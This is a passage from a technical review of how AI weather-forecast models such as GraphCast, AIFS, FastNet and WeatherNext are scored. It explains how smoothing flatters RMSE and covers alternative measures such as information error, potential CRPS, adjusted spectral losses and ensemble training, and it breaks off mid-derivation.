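With the best filter applied to both models' forecasts, GraphCast won on 88.0% of the 1,380 targets, about 32 fewer than before blurring. This 2.3-point drop doesn't show how much of the lead comes from smoothing, because it reflects only the number of wins and not their size. In the made-up example, the lead shrank by two thirds without changing the winner. Lam and colleagues report that optimal blurring rarely changed the ranking but generally narrowed the gap. Before blurring, GraphCast's RMSE for the 500 hPa height was about 7–14% lower than ECMWF's.

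In a second experiment, Lam and colleagues separated blurring from the other effects of long-range training by comparing versions of GraphCast trained on forecasts of different lengths, up to three days. The filter helped the versions with longer training less, and generally only beyond the lead times they had trained on. Training had evidently made them blur almost optimally up to that point. But even with the best filter for each version, those with longer training had lower errors at long lead times, so they had learned something besides blurring.

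The filter leaves part of the smoothing advantage in place. It blurs every place equally, so it has to compromise between keeping the predictable temperature contrasts around mountains and coasts and removing unpredictable detail elsewhere. This makes it less effective for temperature at 2 m. It also blurs every day equally at a given lead time, whereas a neural network can blur more when the situation is uncertain, which may explain some of GraphCast's remaining lead. ECMWF's ensemble mean also adapts to the situation and would be harder to beat, but Lam and colleagues left that comparison for future work because the ensemble ran at a lower resolution.

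GraphCast's development data included 2017, the year used to fit the filters. If this made GraphCast's forecasts for 2017 unusually accurate, its filter would blur slightly too little in 2018, putting GraphCast at a disadvantage. A larger concern is that Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast against the reanalysis but ECMWF's forecast against ECMWF's operational starting states, and these two references have different amounts of fine detail.

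### AI models that smooth less

If smoothing explained the whole lead, AI models that smooth less should lose it. ECMWF has some evidence on this from its hybrid system, a physics-based model that it pulls towards an AI forecast at wavelengths above roughly 2,000 km, so the two share much of their large-scale forecast. In the tropics, AIFS Single still does better than its hybrid, possibly because it is smoother at the smaller scales. But *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) reports that ECMWF's AI ensemble also beats its own hybrid there without comparable smoothing, so smoothing alone doesn't explain the difference. The comparison did not restrict the scoring to scales at which the models have similar energy, a stricter test that some earlier work on hybrids used.

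The German weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst, trained an AI model that was meant to keep small features. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026, *AICON*) first made a coarse version with a 52 km grid, then trained it further on chains of eight three-hour steps so that the loss covered a whole day. They checked its forecasts for June 2025 against weather stations and balloon soundings. It had a lower RMSE than ICON, the service's physics-based model, for most upper-air variables in the northern hemisphere and the tropics. The extra training also weakened features smaller than 1,000 km.

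The developers then dropped the chains and trained the operational version, which has a 13 km grid, only on single three-hour steps. In the summer of 2025 and the following winter, it was better than ICON for most surface variables in the first few days of the forecast, but worse for surface pressure beyond about day two and for the height of pressure levels, especially in winter. It still had less variability than ICON at scales below about 250 km.

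We would expect this change from a broad upper-air lead to mixed results if smoothing had produced much of the lead. However, the two versions also differ in their grids and test periods, and the GraphCast experiment showed that long training chains improve forecasts in ways other than blurring. The results also depend on which data the forecasts are scored against. AICON has far fewer vertical levels than ICON, so interpolating its forecasts to the height of a balloon sounding adds more error. When Göcke and colleagues scored each model against its own analysis, which avoids this problem, AICON's improvement over ICON was considerably larger.

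### Splitting the error into information and noise

Bonavita and Geer proposed a method that needs no filter, adapted from a 2024 paper by Jie Feng and colleagues. Together, all the departures from climatology on a weather map define an arrow in a space with one dimension for each grid point. The arrow's length is the map's activity, and the cosine of the angle between the forecast arrow and the arrow for the actual weather is the anomaly correlation $\rho$. The error is the distance between the tips of the two arrows.

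Let the real arrow have length 1 and the forecast arrow length $\sigma$. The part of the forecast that points along the real arrow has length $\sigma\rho$, which Bonavita and Geer call information. The information error is the distance by which this part misses the full length, $|1-\sigma\rho|$. The rest of the forecast points at right angles to the real arrow and has length $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is the noise error. By Pythagoras' theorem, their squares add up to the squared error:

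$$(1-\sigma\rho)^2+\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)=\sigma^2+1-2\sigma\rho.$$

The best amount of damping, $\sigma=\rho$, follows from the right-hand side. The table applies the split to a forecast with a correlation of 0.6.

| Forecast | Variability $\sigma$ | Information error | Noise error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Damped | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
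| Inflated | 1.67 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 1.78 |

Damping lowers the squared error because the noise error falls by more than the information error rises. Bonavita and Geer therefore argue that a lower RMSE indicates a better forecast only if the information error has not increased.

They tried the split on several changes to ECMWF's physics-based model, whose scores can also benefit from damping. A small change to the time-stepping scheme reduced RMSE in the stratosphere, but it also reduced activity, and the information error grew in some regions. Weaker vertical mixing above the troposphere increased RMSE in places outside the tropics, but most of the increase came from the model becoming more active, not from the information error. Adding observations from a satellite instrument lowered both kinds of error and left activity about the same, as a real improvement should.

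Bonavita and Geer then compared GraphCast with ECMWF's operational forecast from March 2024 to February 2025. For the 500 hPa height, GraphCast had the lower RMSE in the tropics and both extratropical regions. Its information error was also lower, with an advantage of about 12 hours, so a GraphCast forecast for five and a half days ahead was about as good as an ECMWF forecast for five days. For surface variables, including temperature at 2 m, wind at 10 m and sea-level pressure, ECMWF's information error was similar to GraphCast's or lower. Bonavita and Geer conclude that reduced activity contributed significantly to GraphCast's RMSE lead near the surface.

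Smoothing can't easily explain the upper-air result. Damping raises the information error, and removing features unrelated to the real weather leaves it unchanged. In the earlier example, where a model predicts the large features perfectly and the small ones not at all, deleting the small features lowers the noise error from 0.77 to 0.48 but leaves the information error at 0.36. So if a model has a lower information error without being more active, it must have captured more of the real weather. Bonavita and Geer also used ECMWF's own analysis as the truth, which would be more likely to help ECMWF's forecast than GraphCast's.

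Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used the same reasoning for a different purpose. They adjusted GraphCast's starting states for forecasts of 2020, using knowledge of the weather that followed, and cut its average squared error at ten days by 86%. Because the adjustment minimised squared error, the gain could have come from smoothing, but the information error fell substantially for all four variables they examined, and activity stayed close to realistic for most of them. Humidity was the most smoothed variable and the 500 hPa height the least, so a result for the height field is weak evidence of how much GraphCast smooths in general.

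### Can a forecaster game the information error?

The last row of the earlier table shows that she can. If she multiplies every departure from climatology by $1/\rho$, the information equals 1 and the information error is zero. At a correlation of 0.6, she would change "3 degrees warmer than usual" to "5 degrees warmer than usual". Her squared error would more than double, from 0.80 to 1.78, although her knowledge of the weather had not changed.

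Bonavita and Geer saw "no likelihood" of this, because they expected unrealistically high activity to destroy skill. That is plausible for a model that becomes more active by generating extra weather systems in random places, but it isn't true of multiplication, which leaves the correlation unchanged. In practice the information error would not fall to zero, because Bonavita and Geer calculate it for each forecast before averaging, and the correlation varies from day to day. If the correlation were 0.5 on half the days and 0.7 on the rest, inflating every forecast by a factor of 1.67 would lower the average information error from 0.40 to 0.17.

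The trick is visible in the noise error, which rises from 0.80 to 1.33. Bonavita and Geer recommend looking at both errors and at activity. Training a network on information error alone would produce forecasts that exaggerate every departure, just as training on squared error produces forecasts that understate them.

Information error measures how much of the real departure appears in the forecast as issued, so it depends partly on how strongly the forecaster chose to express that departure. Bonavita and Geer present it as a measure of resolution, the ability of a forecast system to distinguish between different outcomes, and stress in their 2026 article that resolution, unlike reliability, "cannot be improved through post-processing". But multiplying by a constant, a very simple kind of post-processing, changes the information error from 0.40 to 0.64 or to zero. The forecasts in all three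 rows of the table distinguish between outcomes equally well, since a reader who knows the factor can undo it.

This affects the earlier comparison between ECMWF's single ten-day forecast and its ensemble mean. Bonavita and Geer infer from the single forecast's higher information (626 against 549) that it had more fundamental skill. But the ensemble mean had the higher correlation, above 0.7 against about 0.6. Scaling up the ensemble mean until it was as active as the single forecast would raise its information to about 730 and reverse the order. Averaging is a form of post-processing, but the mean draws on 50 perturbed forecasts, so it can support better predictions than any one of them.

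A lower information error without extra activity, as in the 500 hPa comparison, is therefore good evidence of skill. The absence of a lower error is weaker evidence of a lack of skill, because a damped forecast can fail this test even if it contains more information than its rival. Bonavita and Geer report that GraphCast had the better anomaly correlation near the surface as well as the lower RMSE. Uniform damping can't improve the correlation, so GraphCast must have been filtering out unpredictable features, predicting the weather better, or both.

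### Recalibrating both forecasts

Weather services rarely publish raw output from a physics-based model. They first correct it statistically, using past forecasts and the weather that followed. A network trained on a score learns much of this correction during training, so a comparison with raw physics-based output favors the network. In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) apply the same correction to both models' output and then score the results with the CRPS. They call the resulting score the potential CRPS.

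The correction turns each single-valued forecast into a probability distribution. It assumes only that a higher forecast should never make it more likely that the outcome falls at or below a given value. For one place and one lead time, the procedure sorts the past forecasts from lowest to highest. It then takes a threshold, such as 12 °C, and marks each day 1 if the observed temperature was at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. These marks are first estimates of the probability of staying at or below 12 °C, which should not increase as the forecast gets warmer. Wherever it does, the procedure averages the marks of neighbouring days in the sorted order until the increase disappears. Repeating this at every threshold gives a full distribution for each day.

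Three days are enough to show the calculation.

| Forecast | Observed | Probability of 10 °C or less | Probability of 12 °C or less | Recalibrated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 9 °C | 1 | 1 | 9 °C for certain |
| 12 °C | 13 °C | 0 | 0, becomes 0.5 | 11 °C or 13 °C, equally likely |
| 14 °C | 11 °C | 0 | 1, becomes 0.5 | 11 °C or 13 °C, equally likely |

The second and third days are in the wrong order at the 12 °C threshold, so the procedure gives both a probability of one half. The CRPS is 0 on the first day and 0.5 °C on each of the other two, so the potential CRPS is 0.33 °C. A forecast that gave the three observed temperatures equal chances every day would score 0.89 °C. Damping the three forecasts to 11.2, 12 and 12.8 °C would leave the potential CRPS at 0.33 °C, because the procedure uses only their order.

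Any strictly increasing transformation of the forecasts leaves the potential CRPS unchanged, so damping, inflation and a constant bias have no effect on it if they are the same every day at a given place. The measure is zero only if the outcome never decreases as the forecast increases. It can't exceed half the average difference between two outcomes, which is its value for a forecast that carries no information.

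Gneiting and colleagues show this with 10,000 simulated cases in which the outcome depends partly on a hidden weather state. Four forecasters know the state, but each reports a different number.

| Forecast issued | RMSE | Mean absolute error | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 3.52 |
| Mean outcome | 7.58 | 5.09 | 3.52 |
| Median outcome | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.52 |
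| 90th percentile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 3.52 |

The first two scores rank the forecasters by how well the number each one reports suits that score. The potential CRPS is the same for all four because they have the same information.

Gneiting and colleagues used forecasts for 2020 from WeatherBench 2, a public archive for comparing weather models. They examined sea-level pressure, temperature at 2 m and wind speed at 10 m, at lead times from one to ten days. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's high-resolution forecast all started from ECMWF's operational analysis and were scored against it. GraphCast had the best potential CRPS for every variable at every lead time. Pangu-Weather generally beat ECMWF's forecast for pressure and wind but did worse for temperature.

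When the AI models started from the reanalysis instead, the ranking for pressure and wind was generally the same. For temperature it depended on which analysis served as the truth, and at very many grid points the differences from ECMWF's forecast were not statistically significant. The method does not automatically favour AI models, since it confirmed that the physics-based models were clearly better among the 2020 models in the first WeatherBench.

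The procedure fits the correction to the same data that it scores, which improves every model's score. Gneiting and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing the potential CRPS of ECMWF's single forecast with the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble. The two were close, but the potential CRPS was somewhat better at one day and worse at seven and ten days, when a real ensemble has useful information that a single forecast lacks. The method works best with a few hundred to a few thousand forecasts for each place. It evaluates one variable at a time, so a physically inconsistent map can still score well. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) develops a version that gives more weight to extremes.

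Recalibration can undo damping at a single place, but it can't use neighbouring places to restore or remove features, so it also leaves some effects of smoothing untouched. In the example with predictable large features and unpredictable small ones, deleting the small features raises the correlation from 0.64 to 0.80. If the forecasts and outcomes follow a normal distribution, the potential CRPS is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so it falls by 22%. A network that has learned to filter its maps keeps this advantage over a physics-based model that doesn't filter them. WeatherBench 2 compared both kinds of model on a 1.5-degree grid, which can't show features much shorter than about 330 km, so any remaining advantage comes from larger features.

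### Why the methods disagree near the surface

Gneiting and colleagues found GraphCast ahead for the same kinds of surface variable in which Bonavita and Geer found no advantage. One study covers 2020 and the other 2024–25, and ECMWF's model changed in between. But the methods can give different results even on identical forecasts, as the made-up pair from the start of the section shows. The last row assumes normal distributions.

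| Measure (lower is better) | Physics-based forecast ($\rho=0.60$, $\sigma=1$) | AI forecast ($\rho=0.65$, $\sigma=0.65$) |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE as issued | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| RMSE after the best damping of each | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Information error | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Noise error | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Potential CRPS | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The AI forecast has the higher correlation, so it keeps a 5% lead after damping or recalibration. It has the worse information error because the departures it predicts are so weak. GraphCast's surface forecasts fit this pattern, with better correlation and lower activity. The information error is the relevant measure for someone who uses the map as issued and needs realistic contrasts. The recalibrated comparison is closer to what users will get if they correct forecasts statistically first.

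Neither result settles how much of GraphCast's higher correlation near the surface comes from filtering. The blurring test addresses this most directly, but its filter works poorly for temperature at 2 m. GraphCast usually had lower errors at all resolutions, but for this variable ECMWF's forecast did better at several lead times and resolutions. A stronger test would filter the physics-based forecast in a way that adapts to terrain and the weather situation, then recalibrate both forecasts at each place.

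Another option is to compare the models separately at each scale. Multiplying all waves of one length by the same number doesn't change their coherence with the real waves, so neither uniform damping nor the kind of filter that Lam and colleagues used affects coherence at each scale. *Leveraging scale dependent accuracy measures for a fair comparison* (Seegebrecht, Wahl and colleagues, 2026) similarly splits information and noise error by scale. The information error at each scale still depends on the amplitude of the model's waves, so the two need to be read together.

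Seegebrecht and colleagues applied the method to several AI and physics-based models, partly with forecasts from WP-MIP. That archive is suitable because its 122 start dates are from 2024, a year chosen to avoid the AI models' training periods, and because in one set of forecasts every model starts from ECMWF's analysis. It also includes analyses from five centres, so researchers can check whether a model's lead depends on which centre's analysis they use as the truth. The abstract for the September 2026 conference talk describes the first results as promising for separating the effects, but gives no figures.

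## Can the training loss be changed so that smoothing stops paying?

Blurring, error splitting and recalibration all try to correct a comparison between models after training. Developers can instead change the loss function so that training no longer pushes a network towards smooth forecasts. Subich and colleagues did this with a small change to squared error, then trained GraphCast further on the new loss. The resulting forecasts have far more fine detail and much stronger hurricanes. But the new loss can't always separate realistic detail from noise with the same energy, and a network can still lower its loss by hedging.

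### Separating amplitude from placement

Squared error at each wavenumber has two parts. With the power $P_k$ and coherence $C_k$ as before,

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\sum_k\Big[\big(\sqrt{P_k(x)}-\sqrt{P_k(y)}\big)^2+2\sqrt{P_k(x)P_k(y)}\,(1-C_k)\Big].$$

The first part is zero when the forecast waves are the right size. The second comes from crests and troughs in the wrong places. It is proportional to the amplitude of the forecast waves, so a forecaster can reduce it by shrinking waves whose position she doesn't know. Subich and colleagues replaced that multiplier with the larger of the two powers:

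$$\mathrm{AMSE}=\sum_k\Big[\big(\sqrt{P_k(x)}-\sqrt{P_k(y)}\big)^2+2\max\big(P_k(x),P_k(y)\big)(1-C_k)\Big].$$

Shrinking the waves now increases the first part and leaves the second unchanged. The table compares this adjusted squared error with the ordinary one for the earlier example, treated as a single scale with a coherence of 0.6.

| Forecast variability $\sigma$ | Squared error | Adjusted squared error |
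|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 1 (realistic) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

Damping the forecast to 0.6 of realistic amplitude, the best choice under squared error, raises the adjusted error from 0.80 to 0.96. The wrong amplitude accounts for 0.16 of this and misplaced waves for the other 0.80. Exaggerating the waves also raises the adjusted error, which is lowest at realistic amplitude whatever the coherence.

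The two losses are almost the same for a nearly perfect forecast. The adjusted loss needs no new weights or cutoffs, so developers can put it straight into an existing training program.

### What happened to GraphCast

Subich and colleagues started from a published version of GraphCast with a quarter-degree grid. They trained it further, first on single six-hour steps and then on longer forecasts, up to three days. This training took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, whereas training a model of similar size from scratch takes about a year. They tested the resulting model on weather from 2022, using ECMWF's starting states as the truth.

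The best-known result is a change in effective resolution, the smallest scale at which a model still shows realistic variability, from 1,250 km to about 160 km. The two numbers are based on different definitions. For the original model, Subich and colleagues set the limit at the scale where five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of their energy. The retrained model smoothed medium scales slightly but recovered at finer ones, so its resolution under that definition would have depended heavily on the exact cutoff. They therefore set its limit at the scale where long forecasts began to have more energy than the real weather. The retrained model clearly keeps much more fine detail, but the factor-of-eight improvement that Garg and colleagues describe is not a like-for-like comparison.

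The evidence from tropical cyclones is easier to interpret. Five days ahead, both the original and retrained versions of GraphCast placed Hurricane Ian, the most intense Atlantic hurricane of 2022, within about 125 km of its actual position, but the original made the storm unrealistically weak. Across that summer's cyclones, the original model's winds were too weak, and increasingly so at longer lead times. The retrained model was about as good as the ECMWF data used as the truth, which are somewhat too weak compared with cyclone observations. The two versions had equivalent position errors, which is expected if large-scale winds steer the storm and the missing detail mainly affects its strength.

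The retrained model also gave more realistic extremes of surface wind at North American weather stations. Temperature extremes hardly changed, because the original model had barely smoothed surface temperature. Short-range rainfall forecasts got worse. Subich and colleagues attribute this to rain being patchy and never negative, so that it doesn't resemble a sum of random waves.

### The cost in ordinary squared error

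In theory, restoring realistic amplitude without improving coherence must raise squared error, by 25% in the example above. Subich and colleagues report errors for groups of forecasts but not the ordinary squared error of single forecasts, so their experiment doesn't show how large the increase is in practice.

The Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute first trained *FastNet*, their one-degree model, on squared error and then continued with a version of the adjusted loss. Its RMSE rose by only a few percent, partly because damping does little to reduce RMSE for the large, usually predictable weather systems that dominate the total error. The developers also chose a training schedule that limited the increase, so a longer or stronger round of training might have raised RMSE further.

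The developers added weights to the loss because, without them, it put too much emphasis on humidity and north–south winds and too little on temperature and pressure patterns. They also gave small scales more weight.

### Did the forecasts contain more information?

A network could restore the missing energy by adding noise unrelated to the weather. Subich and colleagues tested for this with a lagged ensemble, which groups nine forecasts started 12 hours apart but valid for the same time. The CRPS improved for most variables and lead times, while the error of the ensemble mean hardly changed. They concluded that the members had a better spread without a loss of overall skill.

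The copies of GraphCast trained further on squared error and absolute error followed the same schedule, so they are a useful comparison. The table gives the CRPS of each version's lagged ensemble at five days.

| Version of GraphCast | 500 hPa height (m²/s²) | Eastward wind at 850 hPa (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3 | 1.340 |
| Further training on squared error | 82.1 | 1.335 |
| Further training on absolute error | 80.6 | 1.313 |
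| Further training on adjusted error | 80.5 | 1.341 |

For the height field, further training on ordinary squared error produced more than half of the improvement. The copy trained on absolute error did almost as well as the one trained on the adjusted loss, and for wind it did better. Across four variables and three lead times, absolute error gave the best CRPS in eight of the twelve cases and the adjusted loss in the other four. Only the adjusted loss kept the finest detail, so we can learn little about the value of that detail from the improvement in CRPS.

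The lagged ensemble can't rule out noise either. The original model's forecasts were too similar to one another, so a network that added different noise to each would increase the spread and could improve the CRPS, even if the noise looked nothing like weather. A CRPS calculated separately at each grid point doesn't measure whether neighbouring values form a plausible front or storm.

### Matching a spectrum with noise

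At scales where the network can predict nothing, the adjusted loss is the same for realistic features in the wrong place as for noise with the same energy. If the real waves have a variance of 1 and the coherence is zero, both give an adjusted error of 2, while a blank forecast gives 3, counting its coherence as zero. Ordinary squared error is lower for the blank forecast, at 1, than for the noise, at 2. The adjusted loss therefore rewards the network for adding variability at these scales, whether or not it is physically realistic.

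In long forecasts, the retrained GraphCast had too much energy at the smallest scales. The loss doesn't directly reward this surplus, since exaggeration increases the error. More likely, small errors build up as the model repeatedly starts from its own output, especially beyond the three days covered by training. A version trained only on single six-hour steps had a stronger surplus, beginning at about 450 km, and less coherence with the real weather.

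*FastNet* shows how such a surplus can improve a spectral score. Both versions of the model had too much energy near wavenumber 100, which matches the spacing of the network's internal mesh. The surplus grew with lead time, and the adjusted loss didn't remove it. For some variables, it partly replaced the energy lost to smoothing, so the average spectral error fell with lead time. When the developers excluded wavenumbers above 50, the spectral error of the version trained on squared error rose with lead time, as expected when a forecast gets smoother.

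The surplus also appeared as a honeycomb pattern that followed the network's mesh. It was visible in a map of winds that the developers calculated from the pressure field around Storm Ciarán, which struck north-western Europe in November 2023. Penalising errors in the slopes of the fields as well as in their values removed the pattern, but this penalty raised RMSE when used alone. A final version combined it with the adjusted loss and a separate treatment of wind speed and direction, and its squared error was very close to the original model's.

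A forecast can be too smooth and also contain spurious detail. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) examines Bris, an AI model trained on a form of squared error, and finds that its winds are too weak at large scales and too variable at small ones. The small-scale noise affects every output variable and grows with lead time. A single figure for total variability could hide both faults because they offset each other.

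Sometimes a model gets its lowest error by adding false detail. *Vernier* (2026), which models surface weather at scales below a kilometre, applies a spectral penalty only when the energy in a band exceeds two and a half times that of the wind field the model starts from. Without the penalty, the model had its lowest absolute error for wind speed, but it also copied patterns from an embedding, a learned set of input numbers, into the wind. Over flat ground, the embedding accounted for 71% of the detail the model added at scales of 200–800 m.

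### Checking more than the spectrum

A spectrum records how much energy a map has at each scale, but not where the features are. Coherence with the reanalysis is a useful check because unrelated noise raises the energy but lowers the coherence. *Learning to Advect* reports both for the 500 hPa height. PARADIS kept more energy at small scales than GraphCast and was also more coherent with the reanalysis there, so noise alone can't explain the extra detail. PARADIS has no spectral term in its loss, so the loss function isn't the only thing that affects how much detail survives. The PARADIS network moves features along paths that it calculates from the flow, much as some physics-based models do.

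A forecast can have a good spectrum for every variable and still break the physical links between variables, such as the close link between large-scale winds and pressure patterns away from the tropics. Garg and colleagues combined four such relationships into a score from 0 to 1, on which the reanalysis itself gets about 0.55. Atlas, a generative AI model from Nvidia that was not trained on the adjusted loss, kept its small-scale energy through day 15, but its score fell to about 0.40.

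*FastNet* offers some evidence in the other direction. In three-day forecasts of intense storms, the version trained on squared error tended to make the central pressure too low and the winds too weak, although lower pressure normally brings stronger winds. The version trained on the adjusted loss more often underestimated the storm's intensity by both measures, so its errors were more physically consistent. Both versions made the pressure at the centre of Hurricane Ian too high.

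### A hedge that remains

The adjusted loss removes the reward for shrinking all waves of one length together. It still rewards shrinking them only where they are hard to predict, because it adds up the energy over the whole globe before comparing forecast and outcome.

Suppose that half the energy at some scale is over land and half over the sea, and that a forecaster can predict the land features perfectly and the sea features not at all. She could draw realistic features at random places over the sea, leave the sea blank, or leave it blank and increase the amplitude of the land features by 41% to restore the total energy.

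| Forecast | Squared error | Adjusted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Land correct, random realistic features at sea | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Land correct, sea blank | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Land exaggerated, sea blank | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The third forecast has the lowest adjusted error and a perfect global spectrum, but it is wrong everywhere. Leaving the sea blank raises the coherence from 0.50 to 0.71, and exaggerating the land features then avoids the penalty for missing energy.

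More generally, if the energy at each scale is known in advance, the optimal forecast for the adjusted loss is the mean of the possible outcomes, amplified at each scale to realistic energy. When that mean has a coherence of 0.6, amplifying it gives an adjusted error of 0.80. A realistic map drawn at random from the same outcomes has a coherence of 0.36 and an adjusted error of 1.28. The loss therefore still favours an average, now amplified, over a plausible example of tomorrow's weather.

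Subich and colleagues warn of a related problem. Without a separation by scale, a model might make up for missing fine detail by exaggerating larger features. The land-and-sea example involves the same kind of compensation, but between places instead of scales. Their spectra are global, so they can't show whether GraphCast learned to compensate between places. Maps of winter storm Eunice, filtered to show mainly features shorter than 800 km, have very similar structures before and after the extra training, with more variability afterwards. Amplification would produce this result, but one storm is little evidence.

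### Other ways to build the loss

Training losses included the spectrum before the adjusted loss was proposed. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) introduced NeuralGCM, which solves physical equations for large-scale flow and uses a neural network for clouds and other small processes. Its single-forecast version was trained on a mixture of losses. One was squared error with the less predictable small waves filtered out, more of them at longer lead times. Another compared the energy at each scale regardless of position, and a third discouraged persistent bias.

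To set the filter, Kochkov and colleagues measured how quickly ECMWF's forecasts lost accuracy at each scale and removed waves once their relative error passed 0.12. If that error is relative to the variance of the real waves, a forecast with realistic amplitude passes the threshold at a coherence of 0.94, when ideal damping would reduce its error by only 3%. The filter would then remove most waves before smoothing them could improve the score much. The spectral term stopped at wavenumber 42, 80 or 120, depending on the model's grid. The developers chose the weights by experiment: 20 for the main accuracy term, 1 for the same term in the model's internal coordinates, 0.1 for the spectral terms and 2 for bias.

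NeuralGCM's spectra were closer to the reanalysis than those of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather and changed little with lead time, though its forecasts were still blurrier than ECMWF's. The spectral terms made up only a small part of the total loss. Kochkov and colleagues suggest that these terms may have worked because the physical equations already pass energy from large scales to small ones. Subich and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell which parts of the design were needed.

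*Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (Chappell, Arana and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the adjusted loss sensitive to location. It replaces waves that cross the whole map with wavelets, which are short wave patterns confined to a small area. The paper compares three versions of a model with a 1.5 km grid over the UK, tested on weather from 2023. The wavelet version had much more realistic spectra for wind and rain than the version trained on squared error, and only slightly higher RMSE at weather stations. It also generally scored better when the test allowed small errors of position. The third version, whose adjusted loss used ordinary waves, lost more accuracy than the wavelet version and had less realistic spectra. All three versions underestimated the heaviest rain.

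The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wavelets. The wavelet version used its new loss in every stage of training, for both the globe and the UK, while the other version trained on squared error first and then used the adjusted loss only for the UK part. The wavelet loss also adds up energy and agreement over the whole region, then combines them with the same formula as before, so the land-and-sea calculation still applies. Closing that loophole would require comparing energy separately in different areas, but small areas give noisier estimates of how much energy is realistic.

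Developers have also added spectral terms to the training of AI ensembles. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) applies the CRPS to the sizes of the waves but ignores their positions, so that term alone can't distinguish weather from noise with the same spectrum. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports realistic spectra from a loss that scores both local values and waves, but attributes them partly to the network's design. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* finds that giving each scale its own weight restrains small-scale variability better than adding a spectral term. In these models, the spectral term supplements a score for the whole ensemble, which already rewards spread among the members.

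## Does training on a proper probability score end the problem?

A network trained on the adjusted loss still produces only one map, even when several outcomes are possible. An ensemble can represent those outcomes with different members. If a storm is equally likely to strike either of two towns, half the members can show a full-strength storm at the first town and half at the second. Each member then looks like real weather, and the uncertainty appears as differences between members instead of as blur.

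The CRPS, a proper score for forecast distributions, favours this sharp ensemble over the half-strength map that was the best single forecast under squared error. Suppose the storm has strength 1. At each town, half the members forecast 1 and half forecast 0, so the CRPS is 0.25 whichever town the storm strikes. If every member forecast a half-strength storm at both towns, the CRPS would be 0.5, which is twice as bad.

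Subich and colleagues argue that making a good ensemble and making sharp maps are separate problems, contrary to what they call the conventional wisdom that ensembles fix smoothing. They cite an ensemble of 29 separately trained networks that was well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities matched how often events occurred, although every member was too smooth. Newer ensemble models produce much sharper members, but their training scores allow other kinds of error, and some of these scores favour too little spread.

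### How ensemble models learn

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many AI image generators. Training adds random noise to the real state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead, and the network learns to recover the clean state from the noisy one and the two preceding states. The loss is squared error, so the best output is once again a mean, here taken over all the clean states that could have produced the noisy one.

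A forecast starts from pure noise, and at that stage that average is very blurry. The program moves the map only part of the way towards it, then runs the network again on the slightly cleaner result. Each step narrows the possibilities until one detailed state is left, and different starting noise gives a different ensemble member. GenCast can therefore train on squared error without issuing a blurred forecast. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) report that GenCast had greater skill than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

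ECMWF used a more direct method in *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024). The team fed random numbers into the inner layers of a network and ran it two or four times from the same starting state, with new random numbers each time. They then scored this small ensemble against the analysis with a version of the CRPS. If the random numbers had no effect on the output, the members would be identical and the score would be the absolute error. Where the weather is uncertain, the network can score better if the noise makes the members differ.

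The resulting model beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most upper-air variables between February and September 2024, typically by 5–20%. Its ten-day maps showed no visible blurring, whereas those from a version trained on squared error had lost much of their fine detail.

Google researchers had already used the CRPS in 2023 to train an ensemble version of NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) presented FGN, which trains on the CRPS of two ensemble members and combines four separately trained networks into one ensemble. FGN had a lower CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average. It also ran eight times faster, because GenCast is a diffusion model and has to run its network many times for each forecast step.

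### Which models are in operation

ECMWF began running its AI ensemble operationally on 1 July 2025 and replaced it with a second version, AIFS ENS v2, on 12 May 2026. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, the new version produces 51 forecasts, each 15 days long, four times a day. As part of the same upgrade, ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two other outside models.

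Google lists WeatherNext 3, released in August 2026, as its flagship operational model. It keeps WeatherNext 2, which is based on FGN, and GenCast available for research and benchmarking. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) trained the model to minimise the CRPS separately for each variable, place and time. Over six weeks in July and August 2026, they found that its CRPS for upper-air variables was on average about 10% lower than that of AIFS ENS v2 in the first forecast week, although they scored the two models against slightly different versions of ECMWF's analysis.

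| Model | Training loss | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GenCast | Squared error in removing noise | Research and benchmarking |
| AIFS ENS v1 | Almost fair CRPS | Replaced in May 2026 |
| AIFS ENS v2 | Multi-scale loss | Operational at ECMWF |
| WeatherNext 2 | Fair CRPS | Research and benchmarking |
| WeatherNext 3 | CRPS at each point | Google's operational model |

### Small ensembles and the plain CRPS

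The CRPS is proper for a complete forecast distribution, but a training program has only a few members to score. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A forecaster who knows this must submit $m$ independent draws from a normal distribution with the same mean, and she chooses its standard deviation $s$. Her expected CRPS is

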